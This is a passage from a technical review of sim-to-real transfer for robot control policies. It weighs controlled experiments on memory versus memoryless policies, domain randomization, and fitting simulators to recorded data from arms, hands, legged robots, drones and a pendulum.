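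## Does memory help in practice? What controlled comparisons show

GRAM and LocoFormer use policies that rely on past observations. In theory, memory keeps transfer loss from growing in proportion to the length of a run, provided the robot can recover from its mistakes. Whether memory helps on a real robot is disputed, because some engineers have made memoryless policies work on hardware without adaptation. The most useful experiments change only the memory or only the randomization and keep the rest of the training the same.

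### Pushing a puck and turning a block

Peng and colleagues made an early comparison of networks with and without memory, using their puck-pushing arm. They trained three networks on the same randomized simulator: a memoryless one, a recurrent one (an LSTM, a common type), and one that had no internal memory but received the last eight states and actions, about a third of a second of history. They trained a fourth network, also memoryless, without randomization.

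| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memoryless | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless, not randomized | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization clearly mattered more than memory. If the LSTM and the memoryless policy were equally reliable, a gap this large in the LSTM's favour would still occur about 10% of the time. The same is true of the gap between the LSTM and the eight-step history.

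*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (OpenAI, 2018) reports the same comparison on a five-fingered robotic hand. The hand had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 successes. In ten trials each on the physical hand, an LSTM policy had a median of 13 successes and a memoryless policy had 3.5. The memoryless policy often got stuck until time ran out.

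However, the hand kept breaking and repairs changed it, so the researchers tested the two policies at different times. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), they retested the same LSTM policy after changing the equipment, and its median fell from 13 to 2. Changing the hardware can therefore make as much difference as the memory seemed to.

The evidence on randomization is better, because the researchers alternated those trials on the same robot. LSTM policies had a median of 13 with full randomization, 2 without randomized physics, and 0 with no randomization.

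### Walking on two legs and on four

In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020), Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues tested all four combinations of memory and randomization on Cassie, a two-legged robot. They trained each combination ten times from different random starting points, varying 61 physical parameters in the randomized versions. The table shows the robot's average walking time, with runs stopped at 40 seconds. The simulated tests used ten different physics settings.

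| Policy | Simulation | Real robot | Real runs that reached 40 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, randomized | 40.0 s | 40.0 s | 10 of 10 |
| LSTM, not randomized | 23.5 s | 11.7 s | 2 of 10 |
| Memoryless, randomized | 22.1 s | not run | – |
| Memoryless, not randomized | 14.8 s | 12.3 s | 1 of 10 |

Without randomization, memory made no difference on the real robot, although the LSTMs had earned much more reward during training. Siekmann and colleagues think the LSTMs had learned the simulator's quirks. With randomization, every LSTM policy walked.

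The randomized memoryless policies shook so badly that Siekmann and colleagues didn't risk running them on the robot. They think the wide randomization caused this by interfering with learning. The comparison therefore lacks the result that matters most for the dispute. The shaking counts against memoryless policies on Cassie, but it doesn't show how a better-trained one would have done.

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion with the Laikago, a four-legged robot. They trained memoryless policies on a single setting of the simulated physics, and these worked on the real robot straight away, whereas earlier researchers had needed to adapt their policies on the same model of robot. The robot stayed upright with an extra 10 kilograms when trotting and 8 when pacing (a gait that moves both legs on one side together).

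Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and their motors pulled only gently towards the commanded joint angles. Policies without the velocity estimate or with stiff motors failed on the real robot, and randomizing mass, inertia, motor response and delay didn't prevent this. Without the velocity estimate, the robot often fell sideways, even after training with sideways pushes.

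Randomization did help against delay. A policy trained without it failed once the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds, while one trained with delays of up to 20 milliseconds still worked at 32. But the robot's actual delay was under 4 milliseconds, which both policies could handle, and randomizing all four parameters lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second.

The Laikago tests were lenient. A policy passed if the robot kept its balance for more than ten seconds, however badly it followed the commanded speed, so a memoryless policy could pass while losing a good deal of return. Xie and colleagues also tested only one policy per gait on hardware.

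The Laikago's controller as a whole also had a memory, because it estimated velocity with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining successive sensor readings. Engineers designed this memory by hand instead of having the network learn one.

### Three things a memory can do

Advocates of meta-learning expect memory to help by letting the policy identify the context. Memory can also help by filtering observations or compensating for delay, which would be useful even if the simulator's physics were exactly right.

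Filtering means recovering the robot's true state from readings that are noisy or incomplete. For example, a policy that sees only positions can work out a speed from two successive readings. If each reading has a random error of size $\sigma$ and the readings are $\Delta t$ apart, the error in the speed is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta t}.$$

With 1-millimetre errors and position readings every 0.02 seconds, a speed estimated from two readings has an error of about 0.07 metres per second. Fitting a line through seven readings brings the error below 0.01 metres per second if the speed is steady. A very short history is therefore enough to estimate the missing speed, and a slightly longer one removes much of the noise.

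Delay compensation requires the policy to remember its own commands. If a command takes $d$ steps to have an effect, the robot's next movements depend on commands that are already on their way. On a machine with known physics, the policy needs only

$$(s_t,\ a_{t-d},\ \dots,\ a_{t-1}),$$

the current state and the last $d$ commands. An unknown delay is also part of the context, so here compensation and identification overlap.

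Filtering explains the Laikago result well, since the robot needed to estimate its velocity more than its mass. It may also explain why the LSTMs earned more reward in Cassie's simulator. The context never changed there, so the LSTMs had nothing to identify, and the inputs that Siekmann and colleagues list do not include the body's speed.

The robotic hand results fit the identification explanation better. In a simulator without randomization, the memoryless and LSTM policies learned equally fast and reached the same performance. Memory helped only when the simulator was randomized. But removing all the randomization also removed the simulated sensor noise, so part of the gain could come from filtering out that noise.

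Delay compensation is unlikely to fully explain why memory helped on the pushing arm. The simulator added an average of 1 to 8 milliseconds to each 40-millisecond step, and eight past actions should be ample for delays of that size. In simulation, the eight-step history did nearly as well as the LSTM, but on the real arm it did hardly better than no history. That would make sense if the LSTM was using more of the past to identify the arm's dynamics, though the real delays may also have been longer than the simulated ones.

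The arm performed much worse when training left out sensor noise or variation in timing, but this doesn't show that memory was what coped with noise and delay, because Peng and colleagues kept the LSTM in all of those experiments. Memory might still have helped by filtering noise and compensating for delay, since both noise and timing change from step to step.

### Tests that tell the explanations apart

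Experimenters can tell the explanations apart by giving a memoryless policy the information that memory might supply, or by disturbing a policy with memory mid-run.

| Test | If memory identifies the context | If memory filters observations | If memory compensates for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a memoryless policy the true context | Memory's advantage disappears | Advantage remains | Advantage remains |
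| Give it accurate readings of the full state | Advantage remains | Advantage disappears | Advantage remains |
| Give it the commands still on their way | Advantage remains | Advantage remains | Advantage disappears |
| Wipe the memory during a run | Performance drops until the policy has identified the machine again | Drops for a few steps | Drops for about the length of the delay |
| Change the mass or friction during a run | Drops, then partly or fully recovers | No recovery period | No recovery period |

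OpenAI researchers ran the last two tests on their Rubik's cube policy in simulation. The hand flipped the cube repeatedly in 10,000 trials, and the researchers interfered after the 10th and 30th flips. They measured speed using only trials that reached 50 flips. If they had included shorter trials, the later flips would have involved fewer of the hardest simulated cubes, making the policy look as if it was improving.

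Without interference, the time per flip fell from about 5.6 seconds to about 4, partly because the cube's random starting position was often awkward. When the researchers wiped the memory, the hand slowed down again and then recovered, but it was not as slow as at the start and rarely dropped the cube.

When the researchers instead changed the physics at random and kept the policy's memory, the hand slowed down and dropped the cube more often than after a memory wipe. They suggest that the policy was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics. A wrong estimate may therefore be worse than none, which is the usual objection to estimators. But a trial that has lasted ten flips probably has easier physics than average, so new random physics would tend to make the task harder for any policy.

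The best evidence for identification comes from trials in which the researchers locked one joint of the hand from the start. The hand kept improving over all 50 flips, or more than three minutes at about 4 seconds per flip, whereas any gains from filtering and delay compensation would have levelled off within the first second or so. When the researchers locked a joint partway through, failures rose sharply and then became less frequent, but performance never quite reached the level seen in trials where the joint had been locked from the start.

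The researchers noticed that the real hand dropped the cube more often early in a trial and after getting stuck on one movement for a while, though they did not count the drops. They suspect that the memory had not yet captured the cube's properties early in the trial and had lost them while the hand was stuck.

Another test is to train a separate network to predict the context from the policy's memory. In the 2018 experiments, such a network correctly classified the block as larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases after five seconds. In the 2019 experiments, accuracy rose from chance to over 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for its mass. The researchers suggest that mass mattered less because the hand flipped the cube slowly and carefully.

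Being able to decode physical parameters from a policy's memory doesn't prove that the policy uses them. Any summary of recent motion contains some information about the physics, even if training gave the network no reason to infer it. Siekmann and colleagues could recover most of Cassie's physical parameters about as well from LSTMs trained without randomization as from LSTMs trained with it.

The exception was the front-to-back position of the pelvis's centre of mass. The average error was 1.8 millimetres for the randomized LSTMs and 3.0 for the others. Siekmann and colleagues had varied this parameter more than any other. They conclude that their policies tolerated different joint masses and damping, but had to infer the centre of mass because no single behaviour suited its whole range. If they are right, one policy can be robust to some parameters and adapt to others.

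### Recent tests of history length

Engineers now often give a policy a short stack of recent observations instead of a recurrent memory. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) compares stacks of different lengths for Kyon, a four-legged robot that has to keep walking when a motor loses power. Adding one past observation to the current one gave the largest improvement in training, and extending the stack to a total of seven added little. With one past observation, the policy can tell how fast something is changing. It may also be able to tell that a joint did not move when commanded, so the result fits both filtering and quick identification of the fault.

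Observation history can matter a great deal when randomization is wide. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025), policies trained without any history failed to perform consistently. The experiment removed history from both the policy and a separate estimator, so the result doesn't show which of the two needed it.

Many walking policies also have to infer their own speed. The policy in *SleepWalking* (2026) receives the body's rotation rate, the direction of gravity, and the positions and speeds of the joints, but not the body's linear velocity. Shi describes a similar arrangement in FALCON, a humanoid controller whose policy receives the current readings and four steps of history. Its critic, used only in training, also receives the body's velocity and the force on the hands. Removing the history from such a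 policy takes away information about both its speed and its context, so a drop in performance doesn't show which loss was responsible.

The same ambiguity affects camera-based control, where a history can make up for things no longer in the camera's view as well as for unknown physics. *VIRAL* (2025) compares policies for a humanoid that walks and handles objects. Policies with a history consistently beat one that used a single time step, and longer histories helped further.

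Memory can help even a policy that receives no feedback. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) reports that the joint-velocity readings of the Mini Pupper 2, a low-cost four-legged robot, were too unreliable to use. An LSTM policy run open-loop, without feedback from the robot, still made it walk in roughly the intended direction. The policy couldn't have used its memory to infer the robot's physical properties without any readings, so it presumably used it to keep the rhythm of the gait. A fair comparison should therefore give the memoryless policy a clock signal, as Siekmann and colleagues did on Cassie.

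Long histories seem to matter mainly when a policy must control very different robots. Liu and colleagues think a few hundred milliseconds of history is enough to control one robot over a narrow range of physics, but not to control many different bodies. In simulation, the long-memory LocoFormer scored 0.96 on one humanoid, while a transformer with about 1.3 seconds of history scored 0.94. On a robot without ankles, LocoFormer scored 0.87 and the short-memory policy scored 0.07, even though the short-memory policy was given a description of the robot's body.

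Liu and colleagues also examined LocoFormer's internal values while it controlled four humanoid designs. The values were similar across designs during the first second but formed a separate cluster for each design by the fifth second. Filtering or delay compensation would act much faster than that, so the policy was probably identifying the robot.

A policy doesn't always need memory to control a wide range of machines. Eschmann and colleagues argue that memoryless drone policies have to be cautious, but they cite another group's memoryless policy that raced two quadrotors through gates, one with a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 5.8 and the other with a ratio of about 11.

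### When each side is right

Suppose that a run lasts $H$ steps. Let $\Delta$ be the average reward per step that the best memoryless policy loses compared with a policy that knows the context. Let $L$ be the total reward that an adaptive policy loses, on average, while it identifies the machine. If the adaptive policy loses nothing afterwards, memory is worth having when

$$H\,\Delta > L.$$

On the original two floors, always walking fast loses an average of 2.4 per step, while starting fast and then adapting loses an average of 2.4 over the whole run. Memory therefore helps in any run longer than one step.

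Defenders of memoryless policies are right when $\Delta$ is small, meaning that much the same behaviour suits every plausible machine. This seems to be true of the Laikago at moderate speeds, and it is true of balancing a pole on a cart. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a memoryless policy without randomization on one accurate model of their equipment, and it balanced the real pole. But $\Delta$ is large for a machine whose commands may be reversed. It also grows as engineers widen the training range, which fits GRAM's payload test result.

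The size of $L$ depends partly on how quickly the context can be identified. RMA estimates it from half a second of walking, while the robotic hand took nearly five seconds to roughly estimate the cube's size. A policy that takes five seconds to identify a machine gains little in a four-second task such as the simulated pushing episodes.

$L$ also depends on how much damage a wrong action can do. Xu and Tran's first controller for swinging the pole upright switched the motor between −10 and +10 volts in less than 0.05 seconds and broke the cart's plastic wheels within about two seconds, after which no memory could have helped. They solved the problem by smoothing the commands with a filter, randomizing the parameters that mattered most, and gradually widening their ranges. The filter protects the cart from the first command, whereas a policy that has to identify the cart first may break it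 while doing so.

An experiment on a single robot could settle how much of memory's benefit comes from identifying the context. It would compare three policies with the same training distribution and the same amount of training:

- a memoryless policy that receives a good velocity estimate, its last few commands and a clock;
- a policy with the same inputs and several seconds of memory;
- a policy with the same inputs and the true context, which the experimenters would know because they had weighed the loads and measured the friction of the floors.

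The experimenters would train each policy several times on a narrow range of physics and several times on a wide one. They would then alternate the trials on the real robot and score the full return as well as falls. In some runs, they would remove a load or wipe the policy's memory partway through.

If memory helps by identifying the context, the policy with memory should do about as well as the policy that is given the context, and clearly better than the memoryless one after training on the wide range. It should also temporarily lose that advantage after a memory wipe. If memory mainly filters observations or compensates for delay, the memoryless policy should do just as well, because it already receives the velocity estimate and the recent commands.

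Such an experiment would need more trials than most groups run. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one on the pushing arm (89% against 67%) requires about 55 trials of each policy. Peng and colleagues ran 28 trials of one policy and 12 of the other.

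## The case for measuring the real machine first

An experimenter can weigh a robot's load, measure the floor's friction and enter both values in the simulator before training starts. Some engineers think this should come first, because robust training and meta-learning both compensate for ignorance about the machine, and a little real data would remove much of that ignorance. In the two-floor example, an engineer who had tested the real floor could train the robot for that floor alone. The robot would then earn the full 100 or 40, because it would lose nothing to caution or to working out which floor it was on.

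### Fitting the simulator to recorded motion

The standard way to measure the machine is system identification. The engineer sends the machine a series of commands, records how it moves, and searches for the simulator settings that best reproduce the recording. These settings are a single estimate of the context, and the engineer trains the policy on them.

Noisy data make the estimate slightly wrong, and a policy trained on a single setting can be fragile, as the ordinary hopper policies were. Offline domain randomization therefore fits a distribution over contexts to the recordings, and the simulator draws a context from it for each training episode. "Offline" means the recordings already exist, so the robot doesn't have to run again during training.

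Existing methods fit the simulator in different ways. DROID adjusts it until a simulated movement matches a single human demonstration. BayesSim trains a network to turn recordings into a distribution over parameters. DROPO, by Tiboni and colleagues, fits the mean and spread of a bell curve. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, supply a theory for the DROPO approach. (The paper also goes by the title *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*.)

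The data are $N$ transitions from the real machine, each consisting of a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and the next state $s'_i$. With $p_\phi$ for a bell curve over contexts whose mean and spread are $\phi$, the method chooses

$$\hat\phi = \arg\max_{\phi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\, \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_\phi}\big[\,P(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i, c)\,\big].$$

A distribution scores well if contexts drawn from it would often produce the recorded movements. Policy training then proceeds as in ordinary domain randomization, but uses the fitted distribution instead of a hand-picked one.

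### What the theory guarantees

Fickinger and colleagues prove that as $N$ grows, the fitted mean approaches the true context and the fitted spread approaches zero. They assume the following:

- The real machine matches some setting of the simulator, and the recorded transitions are independent samples from it.
- The engineer knows bounds on every parameter.
- Transition probabilities (or densities, for continuous states) have an upper limit and change continuously with the parameters.
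- Every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every candidate distribution. A weaker condition, which allows very small probabilities if they are rare enough, also works.
- Only certainty about the true context reproduces the real machine's transitions at every state and action.

The proof compares the real machine's transitions with those that a candidate distribution predicts. On average, the log-likelihood equals a constant minus the relative entropy between the two. The relative entropy is zero only when the two match, which by the last assumption happens only at the true context. With enough data, the measured log-likelihood is close to its average for all candidates at once, so the best-scoring candidate must be close to the true context.

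This alone shows that large errors become increasingly unlikely. If the log-likelihood also changes at a limited rate as $\phi$ changes, then with probability 1 the estimate eventually comes within any chosen distance of the truth and stays there. This condition can hold even with hard contacts. A foot's motion changes abruptly when it touches the ground, but the condition concerns changes in the parameters, and a slightly heavier foot usually lands in much the same way.

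The benefit for transfer loss follows from the lemma of Chen and colleagues, which multiplies $C$ by $M$ when the $M$ systems are equally likely. Once the fitted distribution gives the real machine a probability of at least one half, the multiplier is at most 2, compared with 1,000 for 1,000 equally likely simulated drones. The bound for distinguishable systems then grows with $M$ and the run length $H$ as $M^2\log(MH)$ instead of $M^3\log(MH)$. The remaining $M^2$ comes from $C$, because the policy that Chen and colleagues built by hand still has to eliminate the other candidates.

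An engineer can't use the theorem to calculate how much data is enough, because the required $N$ depends on constants that nobody knows in practice. Successive readings from a moving robot also aren't independent. The last assumption can fail too. For example, an engineer can't distinguish a heavy drone with strong motors from a light one with weak motors if the recordings only show it climbing and descending. Fickinger and colleagues show that without this assumption, the fit still approaches the set of distributions that explain the recorded states and actions equally well. Any of these distributions is good enough for more climbing. But if the drone later picks up a parcel, it will slow down more if it is light than if it is heavy, and the engineer can't predict from the recordings how much it will slow.

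### When the fit is too confident

The spread in this fit reflects how much the context seems to vary from one transition to the next, not how unsure the engineer should be about a single fixed context. For a machine with fixed physics, the correct spread is zero, and the fitted spread can reach zero long before the mean is right.

Suppose a motor moves a cart by its unknown strength plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and an engineer records 25 moves. The estimated strength is typically off by about 0.2. The engineer also fits a spread of strengths to randomize over in training, but this spread is zero unless the moves vary more than the noise alone would explain. In about 59% of such data sets they don't, so training would use a single, slightly wrong strength with no randomization.

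Fickinger and colleagues therefore add an entropy bonus, which rewards wider distributions, and call the result E-DROPO. They tested it on a simulated arm with four unknown masses, the largest 167 kilograms. They measured the error as the straight-line distance between the four estimated masses and the four true ones.

| Recorded runs | Error with DROPO | Error with E-DROPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.19 | 1.44 |
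| 40 | 3.35 | 2.28 |

E-DROPO did better both times, but its error was larger with 40 runs than with 20, so chance probably accounts for part of the difference. Nearly all the error was in the largest mass. The experiment measured only the masses, so it doesn't show whether policies trained on the wider distributions transfer better.

### Why the most accurate simulator may not train the best policy

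Suppose a delivery robot has to stop before a wall. Its real stopping distance is 2 metres nine times in ten and 4 metres one time in ten, but the simulator allows only one fixed distance. The average, 2.2 metres, gives the smallest mean squared error. A policy trained with that setting brakes 2.2 metres from the wall and hits the wall one time in ten. A setting of 4 metres has ten times the mean squared error, but a policy trained with it never hits the wall.

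If the simulator could reproduce the random distances exactly, the most accurate setting would also train the best policy. When it can't match everything, accuracy and policy performance conflict, because minimising prediction error doesn't account for how much each error harms the policy. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, consider this objective mismatch a fundamental cause of poor transfer. They expect it to matter most when the real system is random and the reward changes abruptly, as it does at the wall.

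Their remedy is to choose the simulator settings $\theta$ by the real return of the policy that they produce:

$$\max_{\theta}\ J_{\text{real}}(\pi_\theta), \qquad \text{where}\quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ J_{\text{sim}}(\pi, \theta).$$

The settings can include the simulated reward as well as the physics. Maximising this objective also minimises transfer loss.

The difficulty is to find out how the trained policy would change if the settings changed slightly, without retraining it for every possible change. At the end of training, the policy's weights $\phi$ have reached a point where the simulated gradient $g(\phi,\theta)$ is zero. If the settings move a little, the weights must move so that the gradient stays at zero, which gives

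$$\nabla_\theta \phi = -\big(\nabla_\phi\, g\big)^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, g.$$

Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Train the policy in the simulator.
2. Use simulated runs to estimate how the policy's weights respond to the settings.
3. Run the policy on the real machine and use the rewards to estimate how the real return responds to the weights.
4. Combine the two estimates and adjust the settings in the direction that raises the real return.

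Anand and colleagues prove that the procedure converges under certain conditions even if the policy hasn't finished training in each round, as long as the settings change slowly enough for the policy to keep up.

One test of the method used a quadrotor that had to hover at a given point, with a second copy of the simulator standing in for the real drone. The training simulator started with half the true mass, and the resulting policy hovered in the wrong place. After bi-level tuning, the drone hovered almost optimally, although the tuned mass still differed from the true one. A small change in the mass was enough for this task, but the same wrong mass might not suit a fast turn, so a simulator tuned this way may need retuning for each task.

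The method also needs rewards from new real runs in every round, and a robot could fall in any of them. Adjusting the policy directly on the stand-in drone also reduced the gap. Anand and colleagues prefer to adjust the simulator because it has only a few physical parameters, while a policy network may have very many weights. They also prefer it because the engineer can still apply domain randomization afterwards. So far they have only small simulated examples, which they present as illustrations rather than a benchmark.

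### Ten measurement runs on a pendulum

Real runs are scarce, so engineers must decide how many to use for measurement and how much uncertainty to leave to randomization. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested this choice on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator, with a hidden mass of 2.0 and a hidden length of 1.5, stood in for the real pendulum. Before any measurement, the engineer's best guess was 1.0 for both.

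They varied the number of measurement runs on the hidden pendulum (0, 5, 10, 25 or 50) and the width of the randomization around the estimated mass and length (from zero to 50% either way). In each run, random torques moved the pendulum while a noisy sensor recorded its speed. A search then found the mass and length that best predicted each next reading. They trained ten policies for each of the 25 combinations, each from a different random starting point, and tested them on the hidden pendulum. The returns are negative because they add up costs.

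| Measurement runs | Training distribution | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Best guess only | −771 |
| 0 | Best guess, plus or minus 50% | −764 |
| 0 | All plausible values, 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 5 | Estimate only | about −420 |
| 10 | Estimate only | −344 |
| 50 | Estimate only | −337 |
| 50 | Estimate, plus or minus 50% | about −516 |

Ten runs closed nearly as much of the gap as fifty. Without measurement, the width of the randomization made no significant difference. With any measurement, the best width was zero, and randomizing by even 20% either way did significantly worse. The range of all plausible values included those of the true pendulum, but training on that range still did far worse than measuring the pendulum. Like critics of robust training, Rizvi and Tomar attribute this to a single policy having to handle the whole range, which makes it mediocre on any particular pendulum.

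The estimates were not very accurate. Their average error was 1.12 at the initial guess and still 0.64 after 50 runs. Perhaps the errors in mass and length partly cancelled, since the effect of a torque on a pendulum depends on the mass times the square of the length. As with the tuned quadrotor, the policy needed a simulator that was accurate in the ways that affected its task.

Measurement also helped more when the initial guess was worse. It raised the return by only 29 points when the hidden pendulum was closer to the guess (mass 1.5, length 1.2), but by 377 points when it was further away (mass 2.5, length 2.0). In the latter case, wide randomization also helped significantly without measurement. An engineer with a reliable data sheet therefore has less to gain from measurement than one who is guessing.

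The comparison favours measurement in several ways, most of which Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge. Only two parameters were unknown, and the simulator could match the hidden pendulum exactly. Every policy got 75,000 steps, which may have been too few for those trained on wide ranges. Rizvi and Tomar also cite two earlier studies in which the simulator could not match the target. In one, adapting the simulator to the task could beat matching the dynamics exactly. In the other, training with random forces did about as well as adapting on the real system.

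Another limit, more important for meta-learning, is that the policies appear to have had no memory, so the study compares measurement with the weakest use of a wide training range. A policy with memory might have worked out the mass and length during the run. But it would have had only one run of 200 steps, while the measurement needed five to ten runs with a noisy sensor, so it isn't obvious which would have worked better.

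### What a measurement leaves out

Defenders of meta-learning reply that the machine keeps changing after the engineer measures it. Aljalbout and colleagues note that wear changes a robot's stiffness and the play in its gears, and that temperature also affects the robot. A battery's voltage depends on its present load, temperature and age, so even a measurement from the same morning can be out of date. Loads and floors change even faster. Weighing a robot doesn't measure the parcel it will pick up an hour later, whereas RMA keeps updating its estimate as the robot walks.

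Engineers also have to repeat the measurement for every machine. The drone policy of Eschmann and colleagues flew ten different drones without an identification step for any of them. A day of measurement is little work for a single expensive robot, but one policy that adapts may well take less work than measuring thousands of drones with different propellers and batteries.

People who favour robust training point out that measuring the machine requires running it. Random torques are harmless on a simulated pendulum, but Rizvi and Tomar concede that they are risky on hardware. A legged robot needs a controller that keeps it upright before it can produce useful data, and EPOpt used a robust policy for this. But a cautious gait may reveal little, like a slow gait that earns the same reward on both floors. More informative movements would need fewer runs but might be more dangerous.

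The most serious reply concerns errors in the simulator's structure. If the simulator treats a flexible leg as rigid, no value of mass or friction will make it bend. Fickinger and colleagues bound the damage in this case. Let $\Delta$ be the largest total variation distance, at any state and action, between the real distribution of next states and the fitted simulator's. (This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.) Over a run of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, their proof gives

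$$\text{transfer loss} \ \le\ \text{loss in the fitted simulator} + 2H^2\Delta.$$

The paper states the theorem with a factor of 4 instead of 2. More data can reduce $\Delta$ only to the smallest value that any setting of the simulator allows. The bound is also very loose. In a run of 400 steps, it is uninformative unless $\Delta$ is below 1/800, because no policy can lose more than 400. If both the simulator and the real machine are deterministic, any error in the predicted next state, however small, makes $\Delta$ equal to 1. The proof also assumes that the simulator redraws the context at every step during training, whereas domain randomization usually draws it once per episode.

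Real robots do better than this bound suggests, since every policy that has transferred came from an inexact simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues say that a simulator can't copy the real dynamics exactly and doesn't need to, because a policy can still transfer if it is robust to the remaining differences. So even a policy trained in a carefully measured simulator needs some robustness.

### Dividing the work

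The three approaches suit different unknowns. Some properties of a particular machine, such as the mass of its links or the delay in its motors, stay nearly constant, so the engineer can measure them once and keep their training ranges narrow. Others, such as the load, the floor and the state of the battery, change between runs or during them. Their training ranges should stay wide, and a policy with memory can infer the current values. For effects that the simulator can't produce, the policy needs training against disturbances or a cautious fallback behaviour.

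Narrowing even a few parameter ranges can greatly help the adaptive policy. With three unknown parameters, the neighbourhood of the real machine held only a thousandth of the training distribution, which multiplied the bound of Chen and colleagues by 1,000. If measurement narrows two of the ranges until they fit inside that neighbourhood, the policy has only one parameter left to identify during the run, and the multiplier falls to 10.

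Narrowing every range would be a mistake, however. If all the recordings come from a robot that carries nothing, a likelihood fit puts almost all its probability on a load of zero. Training on that distribution doesn't teach the policy to use its memory to detect a load. A heavy pack then takes the robot far outside its training range, where the adaptive policy in the GRAM experiments did worse than the robust one. The recordings can't show which parameters could change after the measurement, so the engineer has to decide that.

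In GRAM's hardware trials, a few minutes of recorded walking might have corrected some of the simulator errors that slowed the adaptive policy on flat ground. But those recordings would have contained no data on the foam, where that policy never reached the goal.
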